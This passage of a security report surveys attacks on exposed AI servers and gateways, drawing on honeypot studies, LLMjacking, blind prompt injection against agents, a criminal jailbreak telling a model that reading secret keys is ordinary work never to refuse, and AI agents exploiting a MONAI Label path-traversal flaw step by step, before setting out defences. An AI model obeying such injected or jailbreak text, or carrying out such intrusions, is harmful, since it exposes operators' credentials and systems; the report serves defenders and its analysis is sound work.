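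A server's purpose is even harder to establish from outside. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* examined 254 servers in the European Union and found that 8 to 12 percent had a model loaded in memory at any given time. This suggests that some were in regular use, but a student's experiment can look the same as a company's customer service system. European data protection law may apply to the company's server but not to the student's.

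LeakIX's figure of 12,269 is the most useful minimum for Ollama because it includes only servers that required no login, although some may be decoys. The true number could be much higher, since Hou and colleagues' sample implies about 125,000 in April 2025. Changing addresses and closed servers can't easily explain the tenfold difference, because the servers in the sample did answer. To find out which figure is closer, someone would have to run the same test on both lists at the same time.

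## Who attacks exposed AI systems, and how fast?

Decoy servers, known as honeypots, make exposed servers hard to count, but they also supply most of what researchers know about the attacks. A honeypot has no customers, so anyone who contacts it is either surveying the internet or looking for something to misuse. Researchers can see what strangers try and when, but not how often the same attempts work on real servers. An attacker who recognises a decoy may also leave without trying anything.

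Most of the traffic is scanning. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. Each imitated LiteLLM, vLLM or Ollama and appeared to let anyone use its models. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was running, for example by requesting a list of models or a version number. Only about 6 percent of the addresses, or roughly 680, sent a prompt to a model. Some of those may have been harmless too, since Marr's survey of Ollama servers also sent "Hello" to strangers' models.

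A decoy MCP server produced a similar result. Researchers left it open without a login between May and July 2026, according to a summary by OffSeq, a website that collects threat reports. Of about 1,000 sources that reached the server, 596 used the protocol and 24 exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 commands, read files 255 times and queried the store of secrets 248 times. Nineteen were looking for credentials, and four tried to break out of the container. Tool use rose from 39 calls in May to 877 by mid-July, but with so few intruders, one or two busy ones could account for much of the increase.

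### Attacks adapted to AI products

Some attackers know the products well. In its 90-day honeypot study, Wiz recorded an attack on LiteLLM's preview of tool servers (CVE-2026-42271). The submitted program installed a cryptocurrency miner and then replied exactly as a genuine MCP server would, so LiteLLM reported a successful test. The program also deleted the miner's files while the miner kept running in memory, which left very little on disk for an administrator to find. On a Langflow honeypot, another attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder.

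Wiz also reports *blind prompt injection*, in which the attacker can't see the agent's output. The attacker sends the agent a message meant to make it run a command that contacts a server the attacker controls. If the server receives a connection, the attacker knows that the agent ran the command. Wiz saw such attacks on decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, and the successful ones ended with the attacker installing a cryptocurrency miner.

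Wiz inferred the wording of the messages from the programs that started on the decoys and from published examples of prompt injection, because it did not capture the messages. The programs are good evidence that commands ran, but weaker evidence that a model ran them in response to a message. Node-RED, for instance, is a workflow tool that can run programs for anyone with access to its editor, so an attack that bypassed the model could leave similar traces.

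Skilled attackers seem to prefer the interface to the model. In January 2026 the security company Pillar Security imitated the gateway of Clawdbot, the agent later renamed OpenClaw, which until that month required no login by default. The first probes arrived within minutes. Fogel and Cohen (2026) report in *Caught in the wild* that some visitors tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones ignored the model, connected directly to the gateway and tried to bypass its authentication. On a decoy Flowise server, the security company Sekoia recorded an intruder who went after both, stealing the stored credentials and then trying to misuse the server's AI agent.

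### Using a model that somebody else pays for

In LLMjacking, the victim pays either for processing time on their own server or for each request to a provider. The attacker also stays anonymous and doesn't risk having their own account banned.

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec caught a program that used stolen models to carry out further attacks. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the program's operators mistook it for a real model and sent it their entire set of instructions (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

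The instructions told the model to scan for new targets, break into common kinds of web software, copy databases and credentials, and install miners. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The request included about 74 tools for doing this and a jailbreak, part of which told the model that reading secret keys was ordinary development work it should never refuse.

Symantec's decoy recorded the plan but did not carry it out, so nobody knows how well the program worked elsewhere. A small model on a home computer would probably lose track long before step 100,000. A company's AI gateway would be far more useful to these operators because it can give them access to the best commercial models, although those are also the most likely to refuse.

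Amazon's network of decoys, MadPot, captured similar requests between 3 October and 5 November 2026. CJ Moses, who runs security for part of Amazon, reports that they came from AI agents built with ARTEX, an open-source tool for automated break-ins, and contained the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns. When attackers use someone else's server, its owner can read whatever they send. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, the agents were after the provider keys stored in LiteLLM and in Dify, an agent builder.

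An attacker who has a provider key or the right cloud credentials doesn't need the victim's server. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) put files on a group of decoys that appeared to contain AWS credentials, each of which raised an alarm when used. Over six days from 29 August, one operator took 53 of them and tried each within ten seconds on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The operator chose the cheapest text-generating model available, presumably to check that the credential worked without running up a noticeable bill.

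The operator used six rented Google Cloud machines in turn and disguised the requests as visits from AI companies' web crawlers. A less careful observer could have mistaken this one operator for six attackers, or several dozen. The 11,312 addresses in Vectoral's study may therefore represent far fewer people, and so may the traffic to Zenity Labs' connection-test decoys.

Thieves can also sell the access they steal. Lenhard describes a market that resells access to American models at a steep discount, partly using stolen keys.

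### Cloud accounts, processors and data

Other intruders use the AI product to get into the company's cloud account. MLflow, an open-source tool that data scientists use to track experiments and manage models, had a server-side request forgery flaw, CVE-2026-64849. By 20 August 2026, attackers were using it to steal credentials and other secrets (Arghire, 2026, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*). In the support assistant, the machine that stores a data scientist's old experiment records could expose its cloud permissions this way.

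Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes an attack that began with stolen credentials, not an open interface. Eight minutes later, the intruders were running their own code in the AWS account. They then used 19 identities, some of which they had created, and collected stored secrets, logs and the source code of small programs. They also used the account for LLMjacking.

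Attackers can mine cryptocurrency on an AI server without stealing any secrets, because mining only requires processors, and AI servers often have expensive ones. The ShadowRay attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency, and attacks on Wiz's honeypots commonly ended in mining. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, reports that attackers have used gateways for mining too. Gateways mostly forward requests and may have little processing power, so attackers are probably more interested in the cloud permissions attached to them.

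Ransomware may be another motive. Wiz writes that outside researchers have linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to attacks combining the LiteLLM tool-preview flaw with the Starlette flaw. Wiz does not report seeing Qilin in its own honeypots.

### From advisory to first attack

Publishing a flaw helps defenders fix it but also helps attackers find it. The security company Sysdig measured how soon attackers acted after a flaw was published in LMDeploy, an open-source inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and gives an unusually complete account in *CVE-2026-33626* (2026).

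LMDeploy can download images from links that users supply, and before version 0.12.3 it did not block links to internal addresses. Sysdig put a vulnerable copy online shortly after an advisory about the flaw appeared in GitHub's main database. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared there, although nobody had published a working exploit.

That figure depends on when the clock starts. LMDeploy's developers had already published the advisory on their own project page, and the US National Vulnerability Database had an entry for the flaw the day before GitHub's. The dates in Sysdig's timeline give three different answers:

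| Start of the clock (2026, UTC) | Time to the first attack Sysdig saw |
|---|---|
| Advisory on LMDeploy's project page, 18 April | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| Entry in the National Vulnerability Database, 20 April | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| Advisory in GitHub's main database, 21 April | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig leaves out the date when LMDeploy's developers first published the flaw on their project page, because people can't easily search such pages and have to watch each one separately. That is reasonable for measuring how quickly most defenders must react. But an attacker who watched the page had three and a half days, so the attack doesn't prove that anyone worked out the method in 12 hours. The true interval could also be shorter, because Sysdig could see only attacks on its own decoy, which was not online when the flaw first appeared there.

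The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. They tried to get cloud credentials from the metadata service, checked whether the server could contact an outside address, and requested the list of LMDeploy's endpoints. They then tried an administrative endpoint, which by default needed no login and could disconnect servers that were working together. Finally, they used the image downloader to look for a database and other services on the same machine.

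Sysdig interprets the last three probes, which took 36 seconds, as the work of a script. But they were 17 to 19 seconds apart, which is slow for a script and about right for someone changing a number by hand. It looks to me like one competent person could have done the whole session in one short sitting.

Attackers are slower to exploit some flaws. Wiz first saw an attack on LiteLLM's MCP bypass ten weeks after the fix, and the first reports of attacks on Langflow's CVE-2026-0768 came more than seven months after that flaw was published. Security companies have more reason to write about a flaw that attackers used within hours than about one they ignored for months, so the published times are probably shorter than is typical.

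### How long a new server goes unnoticed

Amazon's figures, published on 3 December 2026, are the best available on how soon attackers find a badly configured server once it is online, as distinct from how soon they exploit a newly published flaw. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median time before an attack aimed at AI software reached a new MadPot decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The shortest time was 87 seconds. Vectoral's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours, which is broadly consistent with Amazon's figures given how differently the two companies may define a malicious request.

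Attacks on known flaws in AI software also increased about ninefold during 2026. MadPot recorded about 680,000 attempts between January and March, and 6.2 million between July and September. Attempts against other technologies grew by 80 percent over the same period, so a general increase in attacks doesn't fully explain the rise for AI software.

The rise in attempts may explain most of the shorter wait. If attacks arrive roughly at random, nine times as many will cut the average wait to about a ninth, even if every attacker works at the same speed as before. The wait fell by a factor of 11, though over a longer period. Some of the rise could reflect better recognition, because more than 70 percent of the AI-related exploits in the 2026 data were new to Amazon.

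If an employee starts a trial gateway for the afternoon and gives it a public address but no master key, an attack will probably reach it before the employee goes home.

### The MONAI Label case

The best-documented case of AI agents breaking into AI software occurred in September 2026, when agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label and took over a university's server. MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models, and it requires no login by default.

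The attack is documented because the attacker left a control panel on the internet without a password. The panel belonged to Cairn, the open-source framework the attacker used to coordinate several AI agents towards a goal. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon's investigators found the panel on 10 September and could read the attacker's prompts and the history of the agents' work.

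The operator supplied the addresses of universities in East Asia and asked for "shell access", meaning the ability to type commands on their machines. The agents chose the methods. Most of their work over about 48 hours was unsuccessful. One attempt took 148 actions and 16 hours. In another, the agents tried over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords for more than six hours.

MONAI Label was the exception. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) explains the attack, which had three parts:

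1. A caller who uploads a file to MONAI Label can give it an identifier. The server added this identifier to the address of its storage folder without checking that the result was still inside the folder. A suitable identifier therefore let the caller write a file elsewhere on the machine, a mistake known as *path traversal*. The agents reached this point in about 11 minutes.
2. Writing a file doesn't run it. In a later session, the agents used the same flaw to put their code in a place where Python automatically loads it whenever a Python program starts.
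3. They then called MONAI Label's training endpoint. To train a model, the server starts a new Python program. That program loaded the planted code, which gave the attackers control of the machine as root.

The training endpoint worked as its developers intended. If the server had required a login, a stranger could not have called the endpoint or uploaded the file. Running MONAI Label from a restricted account would also have limited the damage, because the planted code inherited its root privileges from the server.

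The agents needed a separate session to get root access, although many headlines include it in the 11 minutes. Greig writes that the attacker breached a second university with the same flaw, while The Hacker News says Amazon believes this but has not confirmed it. The operator had given the agents a route into that university's network, so a human was still making some of the important decisions.

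Amazon has moderate confidence that the operator was linked to China, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, the time zone in the settings and the choice of targets. It did not identify a group or establish that a government was involved. It is more confident that the flaw was new, because it found no earlier fix, advisory or discussion of it.

MONAI Label's developers added a fix for CVE-2026-133968, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8, to the source code on 19 October. The fix keeps uploads inside the permitted folders and rejects suspicious names. By 21 November they had not released a version that contained it, so a hospital research group that had installed every release would still have been vulnerable. The newest release dated from 2024. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 23 November, as The Hacker News reported the next day.

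### The attackers' own open panels

Other attackers have been as careless as the operator in the MONAI Label case. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that the security company NorForge searched Shodan and Censys for Cairn panels and found more than 20 open ones that probably belonged to attackers. However, most tools of this kind that NorForge found required a login.

Fourteen of the panels apparently belonged to one Chinese-speaking group, which had set up more than 1,100 attack projects on them. The group mainly targeted organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia, and seemed to want lasting access to online shops and their payment systems. One attack that NorForge found on an open panel had breached a major American online retailer.

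These panels are administrative interfaces, and leaving them open harms people other than their owners. The panels listed the targets' names, weaknesses and stolen passwords, so any stranger who found one could have continued the attack. NorForge kept the addresses secret for this reason. It also found open panels that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, whose clients were at risk of having their weaknesses made public.

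NorForge saw a financial motive behind all the malicious panels and no obvious sign of a state. Snorre suggests that state hackers would know how to secure a dashboard. Amazon's account, published a month later, makes that less certain, although Amazon did not show that its suspect worked for a state. Open panels are also a biased sample, because they only show attackers who forgot to set a password, and more careful attackers may behave differently.

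### Has AI given defenders less time?

Sysdig argues that a detailed advisory is close to a ready-made prompt for a model that can write an attack, because it names the faulty file, describes the missing check and often quotes the code. The company says it has repeatedly seen attacks on little-known products within hours of an advisory, with no published example to copy.

The argument is plausible, but LMDeploy is a poor example of it. An attacker only had to put an internal address where the server expected an image link. Someone who had read the advisory could do this without writing a program, and Sysdig's records contain no evidence that the attacker used a model. Attackers also move quickly against ordinary web software. Amazon saw attempts to exploit a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its publication in December 2025.

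There is better evidence that models can exploit published flaws. AWS gave its own security-testing agent 37 recently published flaws, each in a working copy of the affected software. The agent received an address and a one-line hint for each, and exploited 33. AWS sells the agent and knew that every target was vulnerable, whereas a real attacker has to find out which ones are. Still, the 89 percent success rate strongly suggests that writing the attack is no longer the slow part.

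Criminals have apparently begun using AI to develop exploits. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google found an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that a criminal group had probably developed the exploit with a model's help. The group planned to use it quickly against many victims. John Hultquist of Google explains that this approach suits extortion because criminals have to keep changing targets and can't keep a flaw secret for long.

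Researchers disagree about which attackers gain most from AI. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* finds that unskilled attackers get poor results from AI and can barely maintain what they build, while skilled ones become much more effective. Amazon, however, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. It presents this as an example of what even unsophisticated attackers can now do. Both could be right, because breaking into hundreds of poorly protected devices takes more persistence than skill, and AI agents can provide that persistence.

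AI also seems to shorten the time between getting in and doing damage. On one MadPot decoy, which imitated an MCP server with tools for fetching cloud credentials, a visitor chose the right tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a typo. It set up scheduled jobs so it could return, explored the cloud account, requested a Bedrock key, and tried five ways to copy out the fake data, switching when one failed.

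Amazon has only moderate confidence that this visitor was an AI agent. A person would have needed longer to understand unfamiliar tools, and an ordinary script could not have used them, but a carefully written script might have been as fast. A third of a second is quick even for a language model, so I think a script is a more serious possibility than the headlines suggested. The evidence for AI in the eight-minute break-in is also indirect. The investigators inferred the use of AI from the speed and from the neat comments and thorough error handling in the attackers' code.

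MONAI Label is the strongest case because Amazon could read the agents' records instead of guessing from their speed. Moses points out that an agent that finds and exploits a flaw in minutes will finish before many security teams have looked at the first alert. The agents were not fast in general, since the same records show a 16-hour failure and six hours of guessing passwords, but they were cheap enough to leave running until something worked.

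That changes the problem for defenders more than faster attacks after an advisory would. The university had no advisory to act on, so installing updates faster would not have helped. The flaw was in software that almost nobody had a financial reason to examine closely until someone could run agents on it for two days with little supervision.

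## How is exposure closed?

Strangers need to reach only the support assistant's web chat. The company can close the assistant's other six parts to them, then limit what an intruder who still gets in could do. Measures that keep requests out come first because they also protect against undiscovered flaws. This order is based on engineering judgement. Researchers have tested many individual fixes, but they don't seem to have compared how often attackers break into companies that use different measures.

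### Taking debug features out of production

The web chat's developers can leave debug pages and consoles out of the version they put online. Removing the code is safer than switching it off, because the setting can fail, as it did in Unfurl, where the debugger stayed on regardless of the configuration file. If the organisation that SRLabs investigated had removed its debug page, the researchers' malformed request would have produced a short error message instead of the administrator's password. Removing debug pages would not have protected McHire, because the researchers who tested it got in through an ordinary login page.

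Developers still need error details, which the server can write to a log that only developers can read. The log may contain customers' messages, so it needs as much protection as those messages do.

The gateway's connection test is harder to remove because administrators use it when they add a provider. eSecurity Planet advises operators to disable unused routes and restrict test interfaces to trusted users. The company could block the test routes by default and open them briefly when someone needs them.

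### Listening only where needed

The inference server can listen on a private address that only the gateway and a few engineers can reach. The document database must accept connections from the agent builder and the job cluster, and the notebook server can usually stay on 127.0.0.1. If a component runs in a Docker container, the operator also has to specify a private address when publishing its port.

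Making a service listen only on its own machine would have protected the clusters in the ShadowRay campaigns, whose attackers found them by contacting addresses across the internet. The Claude Code extension already listened only on the developer's own computer, but a malicious web page could still reach it through the browser.

A closed port almost certainly stops strangers from sending commands, because they can't connect to it, but it is less certain that a given port is really closed.

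### A separate network and individual logins

LiteLLM's administration pages and model requests share a port, so the company can't separate them with an ordinary firewall. It can instead put a *reverse proxy* in front of the gateway. This server receives each request first and passes on only the permitted ones. It could accept model requests from the company's applications and administrative requests only from a private management network. Zenity Labs likewise recommends keeping LiteLLM's control plane on an internal network behind a login.

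The proxy should have a list of permitted paths and refuse everything else. An operator who instead tried to block the dangerous paths on vLLM, for example, could easily miss some of the commands that need no key.

A separate login for each administrator is better than a shared key because the company can revoke one person's access without affecting the others and can see who made a change. AWS offers this for Ray on HyperPod, where the dashboard opens through a browser link tied to a particular identity. But anyone who has access can still submit and stop jobs.

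*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, recommends *multifactor authentication* for administrators. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, as well as a password. It would probably have stopped the attacker who found the Agent Platform's master key in a public repository, provided that the master key no longer worked by itself. It would not have stopped the attack on vLLM's video decoder, because that attack used the data plane, which the company has to keep open to customers.

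### Refusing to start without a proper key

A gateway can check its master key at start-up and stop if there is none. It should also stop if the key matches an example from its own documentation. Together, the two checks would have closed all 294 gateways that accepted the example key in Wiz's scan.

A strong key would not have stopped the MCP bypass in LiteLLM, because the faulty code accepted invented credentials. eSecurity Planet reports that attackers exploited the flaw in Wiz's honeypots with tokens as short as one character.

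Hou and colleagues' survey gives the best measured support for requiring a login. Nearly all the Open WebUI servers they sampled refused unauthenticated requests, while most of the Ollama servers, which have no built-in login, answered them. Other differences between the two products are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Safer formats and isolated code

An inference server can receive scoring functions by name and exchange JSON with its other processes, as SecureLayer7 suggested for SGLang. These changes would have stopped the SGLang attack in which a request carried a Python function. They would not have protected McKinsey's Lilli, where the developers pasted plain text from a request into a database command. A safe format prevents code from running while a program unpacks a message, but the program can still use the contents unsafely afterward.

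The company can choose safetensors for model files, a format that stores a model's numbers without executable code. The chat template that comes with the model still contains instructions, so the server should fill it in inside a sandbox.

The notebook server, job cluster and agent builder have to run code, but the company can give each its own virtual machine, with no provider keys and no connection to parts of the system it doesn't use. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write that an AI agent's ability to execute arbitrary code should usually be "curtailed, sandboxed, subject to approval and monitoring, or completely disallowed".

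Isolation would have limited the harm when Langflow's assistant ran a model's code before the user had approved it. It would not have stopped the ShadowRay attackers from mining cryptocurrency, because jobs on a cluster need access to its processors even inside a sandbox.

A little measured evidence supports isolation. The two applications whose defences stopped Liu and colleagues both ran the model's code in the user's browser. A browser can handle tasks like averaging a spreadsheet column, but it can't do the work of a job cluster.

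### Cloud permissions and outgoing connections

The gateway's machine may need cloud permissions to call a few models, but it doesn't need to read the company's document store. If its role had been limited to those calls, the credentials that Wiz's researchers obtained through a pass-through route would have given little access. A narrow role would not prevent LLMjacking, which only requires permission to call models, but a spending limit at the provider would cap the bill.

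The company should not rely on the metadata service's own protection, because LiteLLM can forward the headers that AWS's newer version requires. If the gateway doesn't need machine credentials, a network rule can block it from the metadata address.

Zenity Labs recommends going further and blocking the gateway's connections to the machine itself, private network addresses and any other host the operator hasn't approved. The support assistant needs an exception because its inference server has a private address. The exception should cover only that server's address and port.

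This filter would have stopped the theft through LiteLLM's connection test even on a vulnerable version. The gateway would have looked up its master key but could not have sent it to the attacker's server. The filter would not have stopped an attack on Langflow's code checker, because the attacker could read a command's output in the error message that Langflow returned.

Filters can also miss malicious traffic. In Wiz's study, attackers used *DNS requests*, which look up the address belonging to a domain name, to learn whether a hidden command had run. A firewall that blocks unknown websites but allows every lookup would let those requests out. The second ShadowRay group kept its software on GitLab and GitHub, which a job cluster may need to contact for legitimate reasons.

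### How a repair can miss

Developers often fix the route described in a bug report and overlook another route to the same function. LiteLLM's 2024 guard didn't cover the connection test, and vLLM's developers stopped memory addresses from leaking in one error message format but not another. Developers can reduce this risk by putting the check where the dangerous action happens. For example, if LiteLLM checked every address just before opening a connection, the check would apply no matter how the address had arrived.

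An upgrade may also leave an unsafe setting in place. Langflow's automatic login remained after several fixes, and an old configuration file can still turn it on. Administrators therefore have to check both the program's version number and the setting it uses while running.

The company may have a vulnerable copy of LiteLLM inside another product. Developers often *pin* a component, meaning they require one exact version so that an update can't break their software. eSecurity Planet advises organisations to make sure that none of their applications pins a vulnerable release.

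Advice about versions also goes out of date quickly. On 2 September 2026, eSecurity Planet recommended LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later. Before the end of the month, a new advisory described a flaw that LiteLLM had fixed only in later versions.

Installing every release immediately is also risky. A company that upgraded LiteLLM at the wrong moment on 21 October would have installed the attacker's malicious version. Waiting a few days would have avoided this, but attackers sometimes exploit a published flaw within hours. A sensible compromise is to delay routine releases and install urgent security fixes at once. If an urgent fix has to wait, the company can take the product off the internet until the fix is installed.

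### What secure settings cost

Some of these measures take little work. An administrator can create a strong master key in a minute, and applications that already use virtual keys need no changes. Others need upkeep for as long as the system runs. With an outgoing filter, somebody has to approve each new model provider, and if a provider changes its address, the filter may block the assistant's requests until the company updates the rule.

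If the inference server downloads photographs only from approved sites, customers can no longer paste a link to a picture of their broken kettle on any other site. The company would have to build an upload button, then protect the software that decodes the uploaded files.

Stricter defaults mostly cause problems for people who already have a working installation. Ray's token authentication can stop a cluster from starting if its machines have different tokens, and Langflow's new default can lock out users who never had a password. Some users will avoid these problems by staying on an old version with known flaws. Developers can make upgrading easier by announcing the change early and letting users create an account beforehand.

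There is still a good case for accepting some broken installations, because an operator will notice the same day if a server refuses to start. If it starts without requiring a login, it appears to work, and the operator may learn about the problem only from an unexpected bill.

Developers also have to let people turn off some protections. Giving the setting an alarming name, as MCP Inspector does, makes it hard to mistake for a harmless option.

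### Checking from outside

After closing a port, the company should try to reach it from a connection outside its own network, such as a mobile phone's. Docker can forward requests around the firewall's rules, so reading the firewall's settings is not enough. The test should cover all of each machine's public addresses, including IPv6, and any domain name that points to it. If the company uses a reverse proxy, it should also try to connect to the gateway directly, to check that the proxy can't be bypassed.

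For routes that have to stay open, a tester can send harmless requests with four kinds of credential:

- none at all
- an invented key
- the example key from the documentation
- a genuine key with few permissions

Testing with an invented key is worthwhile because LiteLLM's MCP endpoint accepted one. The tester should try the administrative routes as well as the chat route, because a product such as vLLM may protect only some routes.

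The company can also test the outgoing filter by having the gateway contact a harmless server that isn't on the approved list. If the connection succeeds, an attacker could send a stolen key the same way.

Shodan and similar search engines are useful for finding forgotten machines but less useful for confirming a fix. They store old replies, so a closed server may stay in the results for some time, and they may also miss a server that is still open. The company should repeat its own test after each upgrade and each new component installed. It also needs to test from the office network, which outside scans don't cover.

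### When the company finds an open interface late

Suppose the company discovers that its gateway has been on the internet with the example master key for three weeks. Zenity Labs advises treating a master key as compromised if a default was ever in use. That is reasonable even if the logs show nothing unusual, since Amazon's decoys typically received an attack within two hours. The company can respond in this order:

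1. It blocks outside access to the gateway but leaves the machine running. A malicious program may exist only in memory, like the miner in Wiz's honeypot, so a restart could destroy the best evidence.
2. It cancels every credential the gateway could reach. These include provider keys, the database password, cloud credentials, virtual keys and logins for connected tools. The assistant stops answering customers until the company replaces them.
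3. It copies the machine's memory, then its disk and logs, before anyone tries to clean it.
4. It looks for changes the intruder made.
5. It rebuilds the machine from trusted copies and then enters the new keys.

Administrators have to revoke the old keys, because deleting them from a configuration file does not disable them. The attack on the company behind LiteLLM began with a leaked key that the company had never revoked. On Langflow, administrators also have to revoke any sessions and keys that automatic login has issued.

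eSecurity Planet recommends reviewing every credential, MCP connection and outside service that a compromised gateway could reach, not just the machine itself. That includes secrets that were only in memory.

The company adds the new keys last because an intruder may have changed where the gateway sends requests. If a model entry contained the attacker's address, the gateway would send any new provider key in that entry to the attacker.

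The search for changes has to cover the other parts of the assistant. Someone should check the job cluster for unfamiliar jobs, including ones scheduled to run later, and the agent builder for new accounts and edited workflows. They should also compare the system prompts with the last approved version, since an intruder who changed one could influence every answer without leaving a new program on the machine.

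For model files, the NSA and its partners recommend recording a hash of each release and storing the hashes securely. If a file's current hash differs from the recorded one, the file has changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the file was safe to begin with. If a downloaded model already contained a malicious chat template when the company recorded the hash, it would still pass this check.

Megas and colleagues recommend keeping validated backups of models, training data and configuration files. They also suggest reducing the model's access to data, tools and networks during an incident. This would help if a hostile document had altered the model's behaviour, but an intruder with the gateway's master key would not need the model's tools to keep sending requests.

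Logs can show what the intruder did only if the intruder couldn't edit them. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) therefore advises organisations to send their logs to a separate system and protect them from tampering. Even then, an ordinary web log records the address a request went to but often not its contents, so the company may be able to tell that somebody used the connection test but not which key the test sent.

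### Signs worth an alert

Security teams can detect many of these attacks from what the software does afterwards. This table combines advice from CISA, the NSA, Zenity Labs and eSecurity Planet with some likely innocent explanations:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A request from outside to an administrative or test route | An employee working away from the company network |
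| A request that supplies a new destination address or refers to a stored secret | An administrator adding a provider |
| The gateway contacts an unfamiliar server or the metadata service | A software update, or a cloud program renewing its credentials |
| An AI server starts a command line or a download program | A legitimate local tool server starting |
| A program is running but its files are gone | An upgrade that replaced the files |
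| One caller lists many models without using them | A chat page filling its menu |
| A prompt, route or model file differs from the approved copy | A change that nobody recorded |
| Security software stops reporting | Maintenance |

A new route and an outgoing connection to an unknown server together warrant a faster response than either alone. The company can also ask administrators to announce their changes, so that unannounced ones are easier to spot.

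Zenity Labs publishes the attackers' addresses for defenders to block. Blocking the addresses that sent requests is of limited use against later attacks, because the attackers kept changing them. The addresses of the two servers that collected the stolen keys are more useful because they stayed the same. A past connection to either server in the gateway's logs would be strong evidence of an attempted theft.

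CISA recommends watching for large bursts of activity, which could detect the attackers who tried thousands of passwords. It would probably miss the LMDeploy attacker, who sent only ten requests. Teams need to check the content of requests as well as their number.

The company could also leave a decoy credential next to the gateway's real ones and set an alarm to sound when anyone uses it. The thief in hrbrmstr's experiment fell for such a decoy. False alarms should be rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the credential. However, a thief who reads only the program's memory might never find a decoy stored in a file.

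An automated attack may be over before anyone reads the alert. CISA suggests naming in advance the people who may carry out approved and tested containment measures. An employee on the night shift could then disconnect the gateway without waiting for a manager. Some false alarms would also take the assistant offline, so the company has to decide beforehand which signs justify disconnecting the gateway.

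### What official guidance adds

The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners already contained much of this advice. It recommended hardened containers or virtual machines, firewalls that permit only listed connections, authentication for programming interfaces, and monitoring for unauthorised changes to a model's settings. It also recommended inspecting imported models in a separate development area before use.

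The guidance emphasizes protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This makes sense for a company that has spent heavily on training its own model. But attackers in the honeypot studies mostly wanted keys, cloud permissions and processors, which are valuable even if a company uses a model that anyone can download.

Megas and colleagues' profile adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and proposes a priority for each security goal, from 1 (highest) to 3. For securing AI systems, limiting permissions and tracking configuration are priority 1, restricting unauthorised code is priority 2, and authenticating users is priority 3 with the comment that standard practices apply.

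Authentication probably ranks low because AI changes little about how to do it. But a missing or ineffective login accounts for a large share of the known cases, so the company should not treat the ranking as an order of priority.

The profile is still unfinished. NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. The project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as reviewing comments. The "SI" in the name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

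NIST is also preparing *control overlays*, which select security requirements from its general catalogue and adapt them to a particular use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including ones for AI agents, AI development and assistants based on language models. As of 20 October 2026, only the overlay for predictive AI had an outline.

The examples in that outline are predicting machine failures and screening job applicants (NIST, 2026). Several of the proposed controls, including least privilege, isolation between processes and protection against data leaving the network, would also suit the support assistant. NIST assumes that the organisation already has its standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance, but an employee's trial gateway on a spare machine probably has few of them. The overlays are also voluntary, and NIST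 expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

In its advice of 1 December 2026, CISA responded to attackers' use of AI agent frameworks such as ARTEX and Cairn. CISA argues that they increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the methods or the vulnerabilities that attackers target. It recommends removing systems from the internet where possible, applying updates promptly, limiting permissions, dividing networks and rehearsing what to do after secrets leak.

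The MONAI Label case only partly fits that, because the agents found a new flaw. The CISA measures the university would have needed are those on exposure and permissions.

CISA says it has responded to "numerous" such incidents at government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. The alert gives no figures on how well its measures work, so readers have to take the recommendations as expert judgement.

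Guidance on responding to AI incidents is less developed. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating the agency's general incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, the organisations that deploy models, and their users. In the support assistant example, the model provider could see unusual use of a stolen key, but only the company could see how the thief got it.

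Several organisations maintain shared names for attacks. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues methods of attacking AI systems and ways to counter them, and Megas and colleagues cite its entries throughout their profile. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which links 51 weaknesses in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and ATLAS. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification focused on attacks against AI agents, and the draft is open for comment until 18 December.

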